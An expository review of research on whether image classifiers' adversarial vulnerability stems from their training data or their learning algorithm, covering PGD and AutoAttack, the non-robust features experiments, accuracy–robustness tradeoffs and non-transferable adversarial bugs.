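# Whether adversarial vulnerability comes from the training data or from the learning algorithm

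## The two claims and how to test them

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained classifier to make mistakes when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. A changed input that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Researchers have found such examples in speech recognition and question answering, but most work on their causes uses images, where the size of a change is easy to measure and a person can confirm that the picture still shows the same thing. The two main explanations are that the vulnerability comes from the training data and that it comes from the learning algorithm, meaning everything that turns a dataset into a classifier: the network's architecture, its initial weights, the loss function, the optimizer, any regularization, and when training stops.

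Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look identical to a person. The image network GoogLeNet correctly classified the original as a "panda" but classified the altered version as a "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

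Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's loss, its measure of error, with respect to the image, and moved each pixel in the direction that raised the loss. If a linear classifier has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε*mn*, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of images altered this way, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white.

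### Measuring robustness

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 color images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. These budgets allow quite different changes. An attack that moves all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attack within the l2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the l-infinity limit.

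Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The true figure would account for every permitted change, but nobody can search them all. Without a mathematical proof, the measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one.

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget around the image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step went too far, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defense from the same procedure. Standard training fits a network to unperturbed examples by gradient descent. Adversarial training attacks the examples afresh at every stage and fits the network to the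 attacked versions, so that it approximately solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss on image x with label y. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. At the 8/255 budget it kept 56.1% under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. The gap of ten points between two attacks on one network, with one budget, is a first sign of how much the attack matters.

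PGD can also fail outright. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces one such failure to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions, so rescaling alone can make a fragile network look robust.

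Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that still works when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the network's decision, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. One published CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under all four attacks. Croce and Hein retested 49 models and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models.

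AutoAttack is now the accepted test of adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. Of 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best model without adversarial training reaches 99.5% on clean images. Either the training data or the learning algorithm could account for that shortfall.

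### The data claim and the algorithm claim

According to the data claim, the training images contain patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a change within the budget can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the claim its standard form and calls these patterns non-robust features. In standard training, the loss falls whenever a classifier uses a predictive pattern, even a fragile one. A classifier trained this way will therefore learn fragile patterns, which an attacker can then reverse. Two networks trained separately on similar images will tend to rely on the same fragile patterns, so the claim also accounts for transfer, the success of an adversarial example made for one model against another.

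The strong form of the data claim is that even the Bayes-optimal classifier is vulnerable. This classifier is the rule with the lowest possible error when the true distribution of the data is known. With two equally common classes, it picks the class under which the image is more probable. If this rule is vulnerable, then no training method can remove the vulnerability without reducing accuracy.

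The algorithm claim is that a classifier both accurate and robust exists, and some workable procedure could learn it from the same training set, but standard training does not find it. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent essentially any function, including robust ones, but that this does not guarantee training will find one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that on data made of well-separated clusters, gradient training of two-layer networks leads to accurate but fragile solutions "even though robust networks that fit the data exist".

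The claim that vulnerability comes from the learning algorithm relies on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions and not others that fit the data equally well. Modern networks have far more weights than training examples, so an enormous number of weight settings fit the data perfectly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a simple case, a linear classifier with more input features than examples. Infinitely many directions separate the classes, and gradient training on the usual loss tends toward the one that leaves the widest gap between them, even though it doesn't explicitly maximize the gap. For a linear classifier, this bias helps against l2 attacks because the gap is a distance between images. For nonlinear networks, the known results concern a margin in the space of weights, and a large margin there need not keep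 images far from the decision boundary.

The two claims are partly compatible. Suppose that every image carries one robust pattern and one fragile pattern, and that either is enough to identify the class. The data claim is true in its weak form, because the fragile pattern does predict the label. The algorithm claim is also true, because a classifier that used only the robust pattern would lose no accuracy. The disagreement is over cases where the fragile patterns supply accuracy that the robust ones cannot. Ilyas and his co-authors do not attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset, and they rejected that reading in a later exchange with critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

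### Swapping one factor at a time

A trained classifier, A(S), is the output of a learning algorithm A applied to a training set S. Whether its adversarial vulnerability comes from S or from A has a clear meaning only as a question about what happens to robustness when an experimenter changes one and holds the other fixed.

A data swap changes the training set but keeps the same algorithm and the original test images. Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images, and standard training on them produced a much more robust classifier. Engstrom and colleagues concluded from this only that no ingredient of ordinary training, such as stochastic gradient descent or a particular architecture, produces vulnerability on every dataset. The swap did not fully isolate the effect of the data, because the altered images were made using the internal features of an adversarially trained network,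 which are the product of a different learning algorithm. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also reports that such "robust" datasets still contain non-robust features.

A learner swap keeps the training set and changes the algorithm. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network and an older type of classifier on the same synthetic face images, and only the older type was robust. In a theoretical study, *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) used the clustered data of Frei and colleagues but changed the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, and gradient training then produced a robust network. Such results show that the data did not make the vulnerability unavoidable.

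Robustness gains from changing the learning algorithm on the same data count only if the new learner is also accurate. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats, on which a rule that always answers "dog" is highly robust but useless. If the change doesn't improve robustness, the result is hard to interpret, because the new algorithm may also have failed to find a robust classifier that the data allows. Adversarial training counts as a change of algorithm, since it changes the loss and keeps the images, but it also gives the learner information missing from the dataset, namely the perturbation size within which labels should stay constant. Its partial success on CIFAR-10 is consistent with both explanations.

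On some problems, replacing either the training data or the learning algorithm is enough to remove the vulnerability. The vulnerability then comes from the combination of the two, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage to each.

What we can learn from swapping the training data or the learning algorithm depends on whether a robust and accurate classifier exists. The table assumes a fixed norm, perturbation budget and required accuracy.

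| | The learner finds a robust, accurate classifier | The learner does not find one |
|---|---|---|
| **One exists** | There is no vulnerability to explain at this budget. | The algorithm claim holds if a workable learner could find it from the same data. Fragile patterns may still be what the learner relies on. |
| **None exists** | Impossible. A high score here points to a weak attack or an unrepresentative test. | The strong data claim holds. Robustness requires lower accuracy, a smaller budget or a different task. |

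*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that the limits on robustness depend on the data, the size of the perturbation the attacker is allowed, and the norm used to measure it. The same images can therefore belong in the upper row of this table at one perturbation size and in the lower row at a larger one.

The upper right cell needs to be divided further. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons for vulnerability: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; the data suffice but the computation is intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper constructs a task to show that the third is possible. An ordinary linear classifier learns the task easily, and a modest number of examples contains enough information for a robust solution, but any algorithm that works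 from statistical averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs an exponential number of queries to find it. A robust classifier exists for such a task and standard training misses it, but changing the optimizer would not help. The algorithm claim therefore has to include the condition that some learner could succeed in practice.

### Three meanings of "in the data"

The claim about data also needs to be divided, because a fault in the data may lie in the number of training examples, their labels, or the distribution they come from, and each has a different remedy.

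Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, isolated the effect of the number of training examples. Their first model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in *d* dimensions. If the classes are suitably spaced, one example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. Robustness to an l-infinity change of fixed size requires on the order of √*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and the lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. A robust classifier exists, and averaging enough examples finds it. In a second model, where each pixel is either black or white, linear learners again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy, but a learner that first rounds each pixel to black or white does not. The amount of data needed for robustness can therefore depend on the algorithm.

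Mislabeled training data can also make a classifier vulnerable. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) considered data that fall into small balls of radius ρ, each belonging to one class, with a fraction of the training labels flipped at random. Given enough examples, every ball contains at least one mislabeled training image. Any classifier that fits the training set perfectly must misclassify that image. Every other image in the ball lies within 2ρ of it, so an attacker who can change an image by up to 2ρ can always cause an error. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends this result to all input distributions of bounded extent and shows that the learner's inductive bias can make the effect of the noise much stronger.

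Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, but removing them was not enough to make networks robust. Labels can also be too coarse. Networks that learned finer subclasses within each class had higher robust accuracy. The algorithm matters here too, because wrong labels reduce robustness only if the algorithm fits them, and adversarial training does not fit all of them.

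More examples would fix a shortage of training data, and correct labels would fix label noise, but neither would fix a fault in the distribution itself. If fragile patterns are part of how pandas and gibbons differ in photographs, and robust patterns cannot fully replace them, a million more correctly labeled photographs would only strengthen the evidence for those fragile patterns.

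## Predictive features in the data that small perturbations can flip

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed that the strong data claim can be true by constructing a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The distribution has one fairly reliable feature and thousands that are each barely predictive.

### A distribution on which accuracy requires fragility

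Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* coordinates is normally distributed with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

If *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one weak coordinate matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it about 99.9% of the time. The average has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, because averaging 10,000 independent draws divides the standard deviation by 100. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean.

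An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.06 can subtract 0.06*y* from each weak coordinate. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the average now has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with each coordinate's standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shrink the first coordinate only from 1 to 0.94 in magnitude, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

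Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the robustness of the first coordinate with the accuracy of the average. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · *p* / (1 − *p*),

which is 19δ when *p* is 95%. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The bound holds because the attack gives the weak coordinates exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked example with label +1 and a correct first coordinate therefore looks just like an unattacked example with label −1 and a wrong first coordinate. A very accurate classifier has to predict −1 for such inputs, so it misclassifies the attacked example. The factor of 19 arises because examples with a correct first coordinate are 19 times as common as examples with a wrong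 one.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile here too. It adds up the log-odds from all the coordinates. The first coordinate contributes about 2.9 in either direction, while the weak coordinates together contribute about 18 on a typical example. The classifier therefore nearly always follows the weak coordinates, which the attack reverses, so more training data would not help.

If the weak coordinates are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 in this example), Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reaches over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy when trained to minimize the ordinary loss. When it is trained to minimize the loss under attack, both figures equal *p*. Attacks also transfer in this data model, since classifiers trained on separate samples all rely on the weak coordinates and the same shift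 fools them all.

The conflict arises only if *p* is below 1. If the first coordinate always matched the label, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust by using it alone. The model is therefore proof that data can force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but whether photographs do so depends on how well their robust patterns alone predict the label.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST digits. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they used standard training on only the well-correlated pixels, the classifier was robust. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness.

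### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and their co-authors turned the contrast between the two kinds of coordinates into general definitions. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function *f* that takes an input and returns a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ,

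which means that it correlates with the label on average. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make to *x*. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second condition for any γ of zero or more. Under attack, in other words, its correlation with the label turns negative.

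In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, the first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The rescaled average of the weak coordinates has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95. The ordinary loss depends only on usefulness before the attack, and by that measure the average is the better feature.

For a linear feature with weights *a*, the cost of an attack has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus

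ε · ‖*a*‖\* / ‖*a*‖<sub>Σ</sub>.

The numerator, ‖*a*‖\*, is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum, and the denominator is the sum's standard deviation over the data. A linear feature is fragile when it varies little across ordinary images compared with how far an attacker can move it.

Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the principal directions along which the pictures vary. High-frequency directions, which capture fine detail, were less useful and less robust, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. Goh then added up all the non-robust directions, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label. The sum, built like the average of the weak coordinates, was a useful but non-robust feature.

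Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a related case in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same shape but opposite means. The attacker measures changes in l2 distance, but the best ordinary classifier depends on Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. In directions where the data vary little, a step that is short in l2 distance is therefore long in Mahalanobis distance. For a fixed total variance, an attack with a penalty on its l2 size does least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training keeps the class means but learns a rounder cloud as the allowed perturbation grows, which reduces the classifier's weight on low-variance directions.

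Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People choose which changes count as negligible, and an ordinary labeled dataset contains no information about that choice.

### Four altered versions of CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues ran experiments to test whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features, since the definitions do not establish this. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so they relied on trained networks instead. They made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, used standard training to fit new networks to each, and tested those networks on the original test images.

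For the **robust set**, they first trained a network adversarially with an l2 budget of 0.5. The last layer before its output turns each image *x* into a list of activations, *g*(*x*). For every training image *x*, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimize

‖*g*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *g*(*x*)‖<sub>2</sub>,

where *x*<sub>r</sub> is the image under adjustment. The finished image got the label of *x*. Since the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, anything left over from it should not predict the label. What does predict it is the set of features that the adversarially trained network uses.

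Standard training on these images gave 85.40% ordinary accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where standard training on the original images gave 0%. At half that budget, robust accuracy was 48.20%, and it leveled off at about 48% when Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different attack loss. Adversarial training on the original images gave 82.48% at the smaller budget. Part of the gap comes from a mismatch between altered and ordinary images. At the same budget, the model trained on altered images had about 62% robust accuracy on test images altered in the same way and 48% on the original ones. Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the budget grows, and in a later re-test *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports only 2.0% at 8/255 in l-infinity.

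The **non-robust set** is a control, made by repeating the procedure with the activations of a network from standard training. The finished images mostly look like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person, but the standard network's features still predict those labels. Training on this set gave 87.68% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so matching a network's activations does not by itself create robustness. Ilyas and colleagues found that the results for both sets held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the images do not merely encode one network's weights.

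For the **random-target set**, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class *t* at random for each image. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to minimize a standard network's loss on *t*, and then labeled the altered image *t*. For example, a picture of a dog might get an invisible perturbation toward "ship" and the label "ship". Because the targets are random, the visible content doesn't predict the label on average, and only the patterns added by the perturbation do.

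A network trained on these seemingly mislabeled images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, and they would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs. At least some of the perturbation must consist of patterns that are found in ordinary ships but not in other things.

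The **shifted-target set** uses the same attack, but the target is always the next class in the list. Every dog is perturbed toward "frog" and labeled "frog", and every frog is perturbed toward "horse" and labeled "horse".

| Training images and method | What predicts the training label | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | Robust and non-robust features | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
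| Original, adversarial training | Robust and non-robust features | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, standard training | Features of the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust set, standard training | Features of the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Random-target set, standard training | Non-robust features of the target class | 63.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
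| Shifted-target set, standard training | Non-robust features of the target class and robust features of the original class | 43.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why the shifted labels matter

The shifted-label experiment addresses an objection to the random-label one. An attack can slightly strengthen robust features as well as non-robust ones, and Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes part of the random-label result to this effect. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves its value slightly toward the one typical of the assigned label. This creates a small positive correlation that a network could learn from. With shifted labels, a cat relabeled "dog" still has a value of at least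 0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong class, and anything a network learns from it lowers its score on the original test set.

Shifted labels also show which kind of feature a network prefers. During training, a dog's visible shape and the frog patterns added to the image both predict the label "frog". On an unaltered picture of a frog, the fragile frog patterns still predict "frog", but the visible shape predicts "horse", because every frog in the training set was labeled "horse".

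The trained network's predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%. It had relied more on the fragile patterns, even though the visible shapes also predicted its training labels. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network relied more on the visible shapes, and its predictions matched the true labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained network's output, so perturbations made with one add few fragile patterns for a new network to learn.

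Goh showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. The mixture's usefulness comes entirely from the robust part and its fragility from the useless part. If real networks relied only on such mixtures, an attack would flip the useless part and leave the robust part tied to the original class, so training on the shifted labels would teach a network the wrong answers. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the actual network learned to classify ordinary images, so its features cannot all be such mixtures. The definition still covers them, however, and Goh calls finding a better one an open problem.

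The results also hold on other images. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, networks trained with random and shifted targets scored 55% and 44%. On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection reduced to nine broad groups of animals, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026, getting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. The shifted-target figure is ten points below the original but well above chance.

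### Transfer between architectures

If adversarial examples transfer because networks share fragile features, then an architecture that easily learns another network's features should also be easily fooled by that network's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the shifted-target set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network. They trained five architectures on the set and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. Separately, they trained the same architectures on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them.

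The architectures that learned more from the shifted-target set were also easier to fool. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class, rather than any wrong class.

The experiment covered only five architectures, and two networks of similar design might resemble each other in many ways at once. Still, it connects two things that an explanation based on random quirks would leave unrelated. The learning algorithm also plays a role. All five architectures learned from the same images, so the differences in how well they picked up the fragile patterns came from the architectures and how they were trained.

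### What the experiments were meant to prove

The original paper called vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalize well. After other researchers published comments and new experiments, Engstrom and colleagues listed two claims they had not intended to make.

Despite the title of their paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. accept that adversarial examples can be bugs. Overfitting to a limited sample, for example, can produce them with no useful feature behind them. But they argue that repairing such faults would not be enough, because a network without them could still rely on fragile features that really do predict the label.

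Adversarial examples may not come purely from the dataset, since images may contain a useful, non-robust feature that some networks don't learn. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features responsible, in which case changing the architecture could remove the vulnerability without any change to the data.

They do argue that no single component of training is entirely to blame for adversarial vulnerability. They cite the robust set as a counterexample, because standard training on it produced substantial robustness on ordinary test images. The networks were ResNets with batch normalization (a standard way of rescaling signals between layers) and far more weights than training examples, and they were trained by stochastic gradient descent.

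Stochastic gradient descent could still be the reason that networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images are fragile, if another training method would have found a robust classifier from the same images. Training on the robust set doesn't test this, because it changes the images but not the training method.

The four sets also do not establish the strong data claim. They show that fragile patterns are sufficient for fairly good accuracy and that standard training uses them when robust patterns are also available, but not that accuracy requires them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give an example with two features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training uses the fragile feature, and only adversarial training finds the robust solution.

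### Fragile patterns in other images

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures from which a filter had removed everything except the finest detail. The pictures look almost blank to a person, yet the networks classified over 50% of them correctly. This is evidence for predictive patterns that people cannot see, but the experiment doesn't measure whether a small perturbation could reverse them, which the definition of a non-robust feature also requires. Its advantage is that the images were made without an adversarial attack or any other use of a trained network.

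Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. They trained a network on each set, then took the images it classified correctly and perturbed them toward random classes, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images and tested it on unaltered ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a common diagnosis would not dominate the score.

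On PathMNIST, the set of tissue slides, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with about 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it reached 81.62%, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was well above chance on the other three sets too. AutoAttack reduced these networks' accuracy to zero. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so faint traces of robust features may account for some of the accuracy.

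They also estimated how much accuracy fragile features add. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST. The adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The loss on unaltered images fits the strong data claim, but it is an uncertain measure of what the fragile features contribute, because adversarial training may also fail to fully use the robust features.

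The fragile features hurt performance when image quality changed. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise degraded versions of the images. On PathMNIST, the standard network averaged 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, they averaged 27.72% and 60.90%. PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset where adversarial training brought no advantage. A pattern that predicts the label well on images from one source can therefore stop doing so after ordinary changes that no attacker chose.

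### When fragile patterns mislead on unaltered images

A useful feature only has to match the label on average, so it will be wrong for some ordinary images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined such cases by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 images (10.00%), and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 (4.28%). Across 17 adversarially trained networks of various designs, the share of images that only the adversarially trained network got right ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

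Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", fragile patterns in an unaltered image that lead a standard network to the wrong class. When they filtered fine detail out of the 2,140 images, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. On the images that only the standard network had classified correctly, a stronger version of the filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail thus seems to help the network on some images and hurt it on others, and in this comparison it helps more often.

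The recovery to 31.8% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard network had misclassified all 2,140 images and any alteration that changed its answers could only raise its score. Trimming 2% from the edges, which leaves most of the fine detail in place, moved 738 of the images out of the group and brought 873 others in. Many of the errors may therefore be borderline cases that almost any small change would flip.

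Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail is misleading in itself. They combined the fine detail of a misclassified image with the coarse structure of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the first image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they recombined the two parts of a misclassified image, the network gave the same wrong label 99.9% of the time. The effect of natural jammers thus depends on the rest of the image. The perturbations in the random-target set, by contrast, contained class information that a new network could learn across thousands of unrelated images.

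The affected images also vary with the learner. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups of affected images that different pairs of standard and robust networks produced. They measured overlap as the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47 when only the adversarial training budget differed. It was usually below 0.15 between architectures, so a pattern that misleads one network on a given photograph often doesn't mislead another.

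## Adversarial examples that do not come from predictive features

Critics have challenged each step of the argument that adversarial vulnerability comes from the training data. Its proponents reason that because a network trained only on perturbed, seemingly mislabeled images can classify ordinary photographs in experiments, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the label, and so the vulnerability must come from the data. However, some adversarial examples contain nothing that a new network can learn, and some networks learn from perturbations even when the data have no predictive pattern.

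### Examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. An ordinary targeted attack changes an image *x* of class *y* so as to lower a network's loss on some target class *t*. Nakkiran added a second term, which keeps ten other networks confident in the true class. The attack minimizes

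L(*f*, *x*′, *t*) + average over *i* of L(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *x*′, *y*),

where *x*′ is the altered image, *f* is the network under attack and the *f*<sub>i</sub> are networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Suppose the attack is turning a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so an ordinary attack might make the picture slightly bluer. The ten other networks would respond to the blue as well, which would raise the second term, so Nakkiran's attack has to find some other change.

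Nakkiran then trained a new network and counted how often it predicted the attacker's target class. He also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' shifted-label experiment, which perturbs every image toward the next class in the list and gives it that class's label.

| Attack and budget | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | After training on shifted labels: match with true labels | After training on shifted labels: match with shifted labels |
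|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. Its accuracy on the true labels was well below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations. Such examples are called adversarial bugs because they exploit a quirk of one trained model and alter no predictive feature of the data.

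Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist alongside fragile features. They added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learning against transfer for five architectures. The new point showed almost no learning and almost no transfer, and it fell on the same trend line as the others.

The trend supports a link between transfer and learnable patterns, but it can't explain why networks share those patterns. Nakkiran's attack avoids anything that ten similarly trained networks respond to, whether they respond because of the data or their shared training method.

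Engstrom and colleagues also argue that networks trained on shifted labels prefer the fragile patterns to the visible shapes. This was true of their own images, but Nakkiran measured the opposite for PGD under the l-infinity budget, with 23.7% for the fragile patterns and 40.4% for the visible shapes. The preference evidently depends on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

Nakkiran has a more basic objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. If we change a robust feature's value only at inputs that never occur in the data but are within an attacker's reach, the new feature agrees with the old one on every real image. It therefore predicts the label equally well, yet an attacker can reverse it. By this argument, every dataset with a useful robust feature also has useful non-robust ones, even Nakkiran's synthetic black and white squares, which he designed to have no vulnerable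 direction. Whether a non-robust feature matters then depends on which functions a learner tends to use, and that depends partly on the algorithm.

### Leakage from robust features

Another objection is that a new network may learn from faint traces of robust features. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a single feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Suppose each image gets a random label, +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog", and the attack moves the feature toward that label. The product of feature and label is then 1.1 for half of the images and −0.9 for the other half, averaging 0.1. A linear classifier fitted to these images gives the feature a small positive weight. It gets only half of its training labels right, but it classifies every unaltered cat and dog correctly. If the labels are swapped instead, as in the shifted-label set, the product is −0.9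 for every image, so the weight is negative and the classifier gets every unaltered image wrong.

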